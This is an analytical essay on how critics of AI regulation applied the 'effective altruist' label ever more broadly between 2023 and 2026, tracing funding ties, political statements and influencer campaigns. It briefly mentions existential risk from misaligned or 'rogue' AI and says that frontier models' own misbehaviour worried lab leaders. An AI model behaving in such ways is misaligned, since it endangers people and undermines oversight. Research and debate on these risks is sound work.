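# How the "effective altruist" label was stretched to cover all supporters of AI regulation

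## Effective altruism and what counts as a tie to it

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic and intellectual movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. It began in Oxford around 2009 as a project about giving to the world's poorest people. Some members later came to see advanced AI as the most serious problem of the century, and donors from the movement paid for much of the early work on catastrophic risk from AI. Opponents of AI regulation have since applied the movement's name to a much wider group of people who support AI bills, including trade unionists, child-safety campaigners and Republican legislators. By September 2026 the US Defense Department was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). Whether the name fits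 any of these people depends on what the movement is and what it takes to belong.

### Origins and the ranking of causes

In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, inspired by ethicists such as Peter Singer, decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities. With his wife Bernadette Young and a fellow philosopher, William MacAskill, he then launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income for life. Giving What We Can reports that 11,207 people have taken the pledge, in *We're a global community giving part of our income*. According to MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the movement got its name later, on 3 December 2011, when seventeen people founding an umbrella charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, voted for it.

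MacAskill defines effective altruism as working out, with evidence and careful argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the answer. As a first approximation, "good" means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. He deliberately left out any claim about how much people must sacrifice. The definition also names no cause, so two effective altruists can disagree completely about AI and both still belong to the movement.

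*Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's own website, is even broader and counts anyone trying to find better ways to help others as a contributor to the project. This is welcoming to newcomers but useless as a test of membership, because it would include most nurses and many senators.

The movement's distinctive practice is ranking problems against each other. Members look at scale (how much harm a problem does), neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it) and tractability (how far extra effort would get). *Effective altruism in depth* uses pandemics as an example. Terrorism killed about 500,000 people in fifty years, and COVID-19 alone killed over 21 million, yet the United States spends around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism and about $8 billion on preventing pandemics. If useful work on pandemics remains undone, an extra dollar probably achieves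 more there. Similar reasoning leads members to donate abroad. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, whereas governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one. Many members also focus on farm animals for similar reasons, since the animals suffer in enormous numbers and attract few donations.

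### Longtermism and the turn to AI

AI became a higher priority within effective altruism when part of the movement adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among the key moral priorities of the present. A stronger version makes it the first priority. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* bases the view on three ideas: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and people alive now can affect how good or bad the future is.

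Preventing extinction then takes priority because so many future lives are at stake. Suppose that ten trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth ten million lives in expectation (10¹³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷). Saving that many lives with bednets, at $5,500 each, would cost $55 billion. On these assumptions, even an expensive and uncertain project to prevent extinction can be a better use of money than the best charity in global health. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human values at one in ten over the next hundred years, higher than for any other risk he considered. The obvious objection is that the conclusion depends heavily on the number of future people and on a given project's effect on the odds of extinction, and nobody can measure either.

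Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, had to be persuaded to support work on AI risk. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote a cutting critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early voice on AI extinction, had co-founded the institute. Karnofsky later changed his mind, and by 2016 AI risk was an official grantmaking area at Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. By 2019, on Justen's account, the movement's leading thinkers regarded rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the movement's career-advice organization, 80,000 Hours, announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people manage the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about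 as capable as humans across the board.

Many members of the movement did not fully follow its shift toward AI risk and the long-term future. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), members ranked AI risk in a tie for first place with global health and poverty. About 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said so of global health. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave on average about 35% to longtermist causes, 37% to causes that help people alive now and 24% to animals. The average response to the claim that effects on the very long-term future matter most was neutral, but the answers clustered at two separate points on the scale, which suggests that members were divided.

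Donations lean further away from AI. Giving What We Can's pledgers gave 48% of their 2025 donations to global health and wellbeing and 14% to reducing global catastrophic risks, a category that includes more than AI. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI. Robinson has an interest in saying so, but the pledgers' figures are consistent with his claim.

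Outsiders can easily get a different impression, perhaps because of whom they meet. Pedersen and Moss found that respondents who described themselves as highly engaged rated AI risk higher than less engaged respondents did, and would give 39% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the less engaged. Someone who has built a career in AI policy through the movement is likely to be highly engaged.

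Worry about AI does not depend on longtermism. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe could happen within ten years has enough reason to want safeguards for the sake of people alive today. Within the effective altruism movement, survey respondents who endorsed longtermism did give AI risk a higher priority. Outside the movement, concern about AI is weak evidence that a person is a longtermist, and even weaker evidence that the person is an effective altruist.

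### Size, politics and reputation

The movement has no membership roll, so estimates of its size depend on who is counted. Li (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, counts people by how deeply they engaged with the Centre's programs in 2025. About 58,000 did something to explore effective altruism, which could be as little as viewing three pages of the website. About 10,000 engaged repeatedly, and 4,900 were starting to take substantial action. Most of those 4,900 had attended one of the main conferences. About 2,700 recent alumni of the programs held jobs that the Centre classes as high-impact. Li's figures leave out people who act on the movement's ideas without using the Centre's programs, but they show its rough scale: a few thousand committed people and tens of thousands of curious ones, across many countries.

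The latest demographic data come from the same 2024 survey. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that about 70% of respondents lean left, 68.8% are male and 75% are white, with an average age of 32.4. Only 4.5% placed themselves on the right, while 7.3% called themselves libertarian. The 2,078 respondents chose to take part, and it is not known how well they represent the rest of the movement. Still, having so few conservatives makes the movement an easy target for Republican officials and an unlikely source of Republican bills.

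Until late 2022, few members of the effective altruism movement had reason to hide their connection to it. Its public face was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a very large donor. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Two weeks after the verdict, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and many people in Silicon Valley took the dismissal for a coup by believers in AI doom. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The coup explanation was already widely accepted by March 2024, when OpenAI summarized a law firm's review that attributed the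 dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

Robinson and his chief of staff describe the damage to the name in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). Engagement with the Centre's programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, and the state of the brand made some people nervous about taking communications jobs there. One applicant said she had been reluctant to put effective altruism on her resume, but changed her mind after reading an April Fools' post by a member of the Centre's staff about "EA adjacency", the habit of describing oneself as near the movement but not in it. Engagement recovered in 2025, growing by 20–25%. The damage still makes it harder to say who is an effective altruist, because it gave people with real connections a reason to drop the name at the same time as their opponents began to see a use in applying it to others.

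### Four answers to the question of a tie

Self-description alone is therefore too weak a test, and agreement about AI is far too broad. The table distinguishes three kinds of connection from no connection, using invented examples.

| Tie | What it takes | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal tie | A person calls themselves an effective altruist, or has worked for or helped run an organization of the movement. | A state senator's policy aide used to be a career adviser at 80,000 Hours. |
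| Funding tie | A group has received grants or loans from donors of the movement, or from organizations those donors fund. | A university lab that studies chatbots and teenagers takes $400,000 from Coefficient Giving. Nobody in the lab has ever worked for the movement or claimed its name. |
| Coalition tie | A group has signed, lobbied or campaigned alongside an organization with a personal or funding tie, and has neither itself. | A nurses' union signs a letter for an AI bill. One of the other 39 signatories is a Coefficient Giving grantee. |
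| No tie | None of the above applies. | A pastor writes to his legislator, on his own account, after a chatbot harms a boy in his congregation. |

One letter can create many coalition ties. If the grantee in the example is the only signatory connected to the movement, the letter still gives the 39 others a coalition tie, whatever their reasons for signing. Reaching the same conclusion as the movement does not create a tie. AI safety groups were pleased when the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop the proposal to suspend state AI laws, but that vote alone does not tie the 99 senators to effective altruism. Justen notes that the proposal's opponents included Steve Bannon, the populist conservative and former Trump strategist, and the progressive senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren.

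A funding tie shows that a donor thought a group's work was worth paying for, but the group may never have heard of longtermism. Coefficient Giving became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a pandemic research group, and was an early investor in Impossible Foods, which makes vegan burgers. Neither needed to share its philosophy to be useful to it. OpenAI also has a funding tie, since Scribner cites a reported $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, but few people would now call the company an arm of effective altruism. Justen has a tie through his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is a Coefficient Giving grantee. He discloses this at the top of his guide, then faults every camp in the AI debate, including the safety camp, for echo chambers and hero worship.

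Funding can still matter when it doesn't change anyone's beliefs. A donor who supplies most of a group's budget can steer what it works on, and donors decide which small groups grow large enough to get legislators' attention. So it helps to know how large a grant was relative to the group's budget, what it paid for, and whether the group held its position before it got the money.

The lack of a personal tie to effective altruism does not by itself show independence from it either. Scribner reports that neither Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, nor his sister Daniela, its president, has identified as an effective altruist. Yet eNCA describes Dario as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance, and Daniela is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic himself in January 2025. Their self-descriptions alone would not reveal these connections.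 Similarly, a legislator who has never met an effective altruist may introduce a bill that a group with a funding tie to the movement helped draft. Showing independence therefore requires checking who helped draft the bill and who funds them, as well as the legislator's personal ties. Even a personal tie does not settle whether the bill is a good one.

The policy fights in which these ties come up are, in order of date:

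- February–September 2024: SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) guard against catastrophic harm, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.
- May–July 2025: the state-law moratorium, a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which the Senate struck out.
- September 2025: SB 53, a narrower California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which Newsom signed.
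- June–December 2025: the RAISE Act, a New York law on safety plans and incident reports for frontier models, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after negotiating changes.
- Early 2026: Utah's HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill to require public safety and child-protection plans from AI developers, which the White House opposed.
- September 2026: the dispute over slowing AI, in which leading figures in the industry called for a slower pace and President Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax.

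## Public statements: how the label widened from 2023 to 2026

People who use the effective altruist label against AI bills tend to run three claims together:

- Certain groups have ties to effective altruism (the claim of ties).
- Those groups direct the campaign for AI regulation (the claim of control).
- Public worry about AI is itself their product (the claim of manufactured worry).

Claims of ties, control and manufactured worry each need different evidence. Grant records or an employment history can establish a tie. Establishing control requires finding out who drafted the bills and recruited their supporters, and whether those supporters would have acted anyway. The claim that worry was manufactured is about why millions of people believe what they do, which a list of grants can't settle. Between 2023 and 2026, people applied the label more widely and made larger claims with it, but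 most of the evidence they offered was still evidence of ties.

### Named groups, 2023–2024

Early reporting focused on identifiable people. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article from around January 2024, defined the group more loosely, describing "a small army of adherents" to effective altruism who were "dominating" how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. It also cited observers who thought the movement had become a cult. The group was still small, but the word "adherents" implied that its members believed in effective altruism, which funding alone does not show.

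The label entered the debate over state legislation in the summer of 2024, during the fight over SB 1047. Someone had posted a list of organizations affiliated with effective altruism that supported the bill, some of which received money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, rightly calls this a dismissive swipe, but taken literally it covered only the organizations on the list, and the label fit at least some of them. One prominent supporter of the bill, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funds.

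Tan's remark was misleading because it left out the bill's other supporters. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists in the field, and the state Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May. Tan never called the senators effective altruists, but anyone who knew the bill only from his reply would have thought that only effective altruists supported it.

Opponents of SB 1047 made arguments that did not depend on who funded its supporters. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thought the bill would not produce sensible regulation. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, objected that developers would have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury while a small unelected board could change the standards. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, agreed that developers should be more accountable, but warned that the bill could also cover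 models trained by public bodies and groups of researchers.

Anthropic also withheld its support for the bill. Dario Amodei said in June 2024 that it was too early for this kind of regulation. Two years later, President Trump's allies presented Amodei as a founding father of effective altruism, although he had declined to back the bill that Tan had attributed to the movement.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex", 2025

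"Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks AI may cause human extinction. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, extended it to "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks used the phrase for a network of effective altruist billionaires who, he said, had spent about $1 billion turning the public against AI.

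Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that warn about AI or want strict rules for it, and traced much of their money to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. By her count, they had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source. She concluded that the network was "top down", not grassroots. Her conclusion was about organizations, and her map also included university labs and blogs that use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate.

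Sacks also claimed that worry about AI was manufactured. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and blamed the gap on "propaganda money". The poll doesn't support that explanation, because the two countries differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's spending. Testing it would require knowing, at least, whether American opinion got worse after the money arrived and whether it got worse among the people the messages reached.

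Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg another reason to doubt that donors had bought public opinion. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. His argument has weakened with time. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

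There is better evidence for Sacks's claim than the poll he chose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays popular YouTube creators to make videos about the danger of AI. The videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The money bought ControlAI a much larger audience than it could have reached alone, though we can't tell from view counts whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

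Other writers applied the label to groups active in Republican states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. The project's policy director had also worked there, and the project does not publish its donors. Reporting these personal ties is useful, but the headline's reference to the "Left" also relies on Moskovitz's donations to Democrats. In May 2026, the outlet's *From effective altruists to MAGA* raised the possibility that Amy Kremer of the conservative group Humans First was the "witting or unwitting" face of a movement launched by effective altruists. Including "unwitting" participants allows the label to cover people who do not share effective altruist beliefs, know of the connection or receive anything from effective altruists.

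### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts warning about AI. The posts drew 173 million views, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to control the pace of development. More than 1,000 employees of AI labs had endorsed the idea in July.

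Within days, on 14 September, the Free Press published a reply by Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defense-software company Palantir. Sankar (2026) wrote in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* that effective altruism is "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse", and that its ideas and money run through the institutions that build AI and want to govern it. He compared "EA doomsayers" to Lenin's vanguard, a small cadre who believe they know the future and are entitled to force everyone else into line. Tan's remark had been about a list of organizations, but Sankar's claim covered the whole public discussion of AI safety, including participants who had never heard of effective altruism.

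The Defense Department named no one when it posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". Scribner reports that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, then told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Michael thus treated the movement and the push for safety as one thing with one source. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected instead to pressure on the armed forces. Nolan and Forlini quote him calling effective altruism "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission", a complaint that does not depend on any state having proposed an AI bill.

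By then even neutral descriptions of the movement had begun to shift. The summary of Gold's (2026) article *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* identifies effective altruists as people "who focus on reducing harm from the tech" and weigh its advancement against its risks. This definition omits the movement's work on bednets and farm animals, so it could equally describe a nurse, a bishop or a Republican senator with the same attitude to AI.

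Many of the people who wanted AI to slow down that month were not effective altruists. One was Altman, whom two directors with links to the movement had helped dismiss in 2023. Curi (2026) reports in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that Coxon was due to appear with Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon at an event for "pro-human" AI on 15 September. Others wanted intervention because they rejected the movement's view of AI. Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that the labs are unsafe to leave alone because of their faith in superintelligence.

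The administration had also adopted some of the policies it was attributing to the movement. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (May 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by a Commerce Department center. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the president's new AI task force asked Michael himself to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Incident reporting is among the main requirements of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

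*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo about effective altruism was circulating in the White House in late September. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy of the memo, which was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline", named Dario and Daniela Amodei among those who built the movement's network, and called their family and professional connections "The Anthropic knot". The memo also dwelt on abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly tying any of them to Dario Amodei. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's surrogates found Dario Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told the reporters that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

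Meanwhile, writers on the left associated the movement with the other side of the dispute. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published by the New Republic in October, argued that the movement's real constituency was the Silicon Valley elite, who had embraced it as a justification for oligarchy. The magazine tagged the article with the names of Musk and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Sankar's company. The conservative attacks continued after the November midterms. Billy Atwell's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026), a column published on the site Townhall on 6 December, treated the movement and "AI-driven morality" as a single subject.

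The table sorts the main statements by the claims they make.

| Date | Statement | Whom it covered | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Politico on fellows paid by Open Philanthropy | The fellows and the nonprofit that placed them | Ties |
| Around January 2024 | "A small army of adherents" | Effective altruists working on AI policy in Washington | Ties and control |
| July 2024 | Tan: "EA just doing EA things" | Listed organizations that backed SB 1047 | Ties, with a hint of control |
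| November 2025 | Sacks: "Doomer Industrial Complex" | A few donors, hundreds of groups and, as their dupes, the worried public | Ties, control and manufactured worry |
| September 2026 | Sankar: "unseen force" | Everyone who warns about AI | Ties and control |
| September 2026 | Defense Department: "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Nobody by name | None that anyone could check |
| September 2026 | Michael: a "deep-rooted ideology" | The whole push for AI safety | Control, in the sense of a common origin |
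| September 2026 | White House memo: "the AI-doom pipeline" | The movement and the leaders of Anthropic | Ties and control, with a hint of manufactured worry |

The philosopher Peter Singer, a supporter of the movement, lent some support to the claim of control. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), a reply to the Pentagon, he wrote that effective altruists had "inspired" leaders at AI labs to call for pacing. Inspiring the leaders is much weaker than directing them, and their own models' misbehavior also gave them cause for concern. But critics can fairly quote Singer, because he was claiming credit for real influence.

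### Who spread the message

Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, tried to find out who was behind the September backlash. His group campaigns for more oversight of AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where his analysis appeared on 25 September. Using AI tools, he ran keyword searches on X and collected more than 10,000 posts. He identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Others linked AI safety to the "woke left", criticized METR (a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models), or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long been around, but each spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation.

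Johnston found that an overlapping set of accounts had written and amplified much of this material. They included:

- the White House;
- the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz;
- Leading the Future, a super PAC that the firm helps to fund;
- the advocacy groups Alliance for the Future and Innovation Council Action;
- the All-In podcast, which has ties to the White House and to Innovation Council Action.

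Innovation Council Action connects the industry's cause to Trump's circle. Taylor Budowich, a longtime Trump adviser, leads the group, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. The group does not disclose its donors, so calling it an industry group is based on those personal connections.

A later investigation added some evidence that influencers were paid. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, Philip Dowdell followed the shortened links in influencers' posts and found that many passed through the same tracking address before reaching the promoted article. He traced the address to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. More than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns.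 Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", but more called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke" or defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Three were cautious about AI.

Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the senior policy adviser of Innovation Council Action, which Model Republic also links to Sacks. This does not show that the group paid for the campaigns, since another client might have liked the articles. Urban Legend declined to comment.

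Despite its size, Johnston's analysis has weaknesses. He searched for attacks and then looked at who made them, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism of AI safety came from accounts with an interest in the industry. The September spike is weak evidence of coordination, because a resignation viewed 173 million times would have provoked a burst of replies anyway. Some of the heaviest posters also had no known industry ties. Johnston names Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams (who calls himself the "Health Ranger") and Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who thinks safety fears are industry hype. Adams and Stewartson presumably formed their views without a super PAC's influence.

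Johnston also uses the reasoning he criticizes. His opponents conclude from its funding that worry about AI is fake, and he suspects the same of the backlash for the same reason. He more or less concedes this when he writes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Safety campaigners also had substantial funding. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the $80 million came from Anthropic. Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million, but Hashim and Irwin found that it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while PACs on the safety side had become a major source of campaign money. The backlash came partly from people with a financial stake in it and partly from ordinary disagreement, though nobody has measured how much came from each.

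### The arguments behind the label

Most of these statements rely on one of four arguments. All four shift attention away from the bills themselves, but each is sometimes a fair inference.

Sacks inferred motive from funding when he used the phrase "propaganda money". Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, made a similar inference when he told the New York Post about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". To support him, the Post cited a Bull Moose Project report that a network of donors centered on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article deceptive. The Post's own summary accounts for only $611 million in donations to candidates, undisclosed-donor groups and AI safety organizations, about a tenth of the larger figure. Leamer's group gets money from Leading the Future, so the inference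 from funding to motive would also apply to him.

It is fair to raise a speaker's funding when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Suppose a computer scientist tells a legislative committee that no company could carry out the tests in a bill. Few of the members can check this. If an AI company pays for her laboratory and she hasn't disclosed it, they have good reason to discount her testimony and to wonder what else she left out. A witness for the bill who hides a grant from Coefficient Giving should be treated the same way. But the members can read the bill themselves, and its wording is the same whoever sponsors it.

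By this standard, the Secure AI Project's silence about its donors is a legitimate complaint. Transformer, edited by Shakeel Hashim, a former head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes the same complaint about safety PACs in general. It notes that Leading the Future, the super PAC on the other side, discloses all its direct donors, although the advocacy group it funds almost certainly has other donors. Adelstein replied to Sacks that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a risk. He is right about that, but it does little to help a legislator decide which expert to believe.

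Guilt by association discredits someone through a link to a disliked person, and the link need not be financial. David Strom (2026) uses it in the headline *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. FTX did invest about $500 million in Anthropic before FTX collapsed, which gives "financial" a basis, but the investment does not support "spiritual", the word that carries the insult. The link is even weaker in the White House memo. Curi and Caputo observed that it includes a deliberate mention of Bankman-Fried but does not link him to the positions on the list.

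The chains of association can get very long. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) casts suspicion on an AI safety researcher for a past fellowship at the German Marshall Fund, because the fund had created a dashboard called Hamilton 68, which the foundation regards as part of a censorship industry. It also casts suspicion on METR for working with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government, a standard that would also implicate the Pentagon's contractors.

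Critics on the left do something similar with "TESCREAL", an acronym that groups effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism and several other philosophies. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects that the writer Émile Torres treats people who hold one of these ideas as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. An association is relevant when it bears on the conduct in question. If a lobbying group had knowingly kept money that FTX took from its customers, legislators could reasonably question that group's honesty, but its conduct would not be evidence about another group that supported the same bill.

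Other critics attacked the movement's oddest beliefs instead of the bill. Sankar told his readers that according to effective altruism "shrimp welfare is an urgent priority", and the memo's author accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". The Foundation for Freedom Online pointed to the "open borders" views of METR's chief executive. The tactic works because some effective altruists do hold these positions. But the positions have no bearing on SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and addressed the danger that someone would use one to build weapons of mass destruction or attack critical infrastructure.

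It is fair to criticize a strange belief when the case for a bill rests on it. If a senator defended an expensive law by saying it protected ten trillion future people, opponents could fairly ask why those people should count as much as our own children. If a bill gave legal protection to AI systems, the movement's views on machine minds would matter a great deal. Otherwise, people's oddness is a poor argument against regulation, since it can also be used to argue for it. A White House official told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" to meet Trump. Newport thinks the people at the labs are "far too weird" to be trusted with their own plans, and he sees this as a reason to intervene.

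Singer responded to the line about shrimp by saying that donors who followed GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good defense of the movement, but it is no more relevant to AI regulation than the line about shrimp. Singer also attacked his opponents, bringing up Trump's approval rating and cuts to foreign aid. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a skeptical essay on the movement's own forum, recommends a better rule, which is to judge an argument "on its merits and not the pedigree of its proponent". The rule was hard to follow even in that essay, where it comes just after a passage on how clever people talk themselves into things.

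The last argument is that denying a tie to effective altruism is a sign of hiding one. Hardly anyone says this outright, but phrases such as "unseen force" and "witting or unwitting" have the same effect, because anyone who denies a tie can still be accused of hiding it or failing to notice it.

A denial cannot make it more likely that a campaigner has ties to effective altruism, as long as the people without ties also deny having them. Suppose that 100 people campaign for a bill and 20 of them have ties. When a reporter asks, half of the 20 falsely deny it, and the other 80 truthfully deny it. Of the 90 people who deny a tie, 10 have one, or about 11%, compared with 20% of all the campaigners. If all 20 had lied, the chance that someone who denied a tie had one would still be 20%.

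Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Scribner cites Time's finding that the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Readers who know this, and know that Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy, may fairly think that the company is playing down its past. But this evidence does not show that she secretly calls herself an effective altruist, or that a bill is bad because Anthropic supports it.

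When Jacob Coxon resigned, he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, accepts in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon's fear seems sincere. But he argues that Coxon had belonged to an organized ideological group before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that his resignation was part of the group's media strategy. Much of the public had heard that Coxon was a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. If Goertzel is right about the history, that story was wrong, and people who trusted Coxon because they thought he had changed his mind should trust him somewhat less, though they would still have to decide whether the labs were doing what he described.

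## AI ethics researchers: what they publish and with whom

Some of the harshest critics of effective altruism want governments to regulate AI. Many of them work in AI ethics, which deals with harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces the field to studies of systems already in use. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that the accuracy of face-analysis software varied with race and gender, and a year later other researchers found that a health-care algorithm was referring too few Black patients.

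Ethics researchers often agree with people who fear an AI catastrophe about regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) says the two groups support many of the same policy proposals. Yet leading ethics researchers have spent years attacking effective altruism.

### The case against the movement

Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google over a paper on the dangers of large language models, then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, she published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in Wired. She described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, and objected that its ideas were driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems, ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'"

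Gebru blamed the movement for speeding the industry up, whereas Sacks and Sankar later blamed it for holding the industry back. OpenAI and Anthropic both had early ties to the movement, which gives her claim some support, but those ties do not show that the companies would have raced any less without it.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres then developed a broader argument about where the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page, they coined that acronym in 2023. It stands for transhumanism (using technology to enhance humans), extropianism (an early, optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), rationalism (here, an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

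Gebru and Torres argue in the journal First Monday that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. In their view, the eugenicists' prejudices, including racism and ableism, remain widespread among people building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. Silva and Oduro accept this account and focus on the role of fear of extinction in it. They argue that believers have a reason to build AGI before anyone else does, because a technology powerful enough to create a utopia could also destroy humanity.

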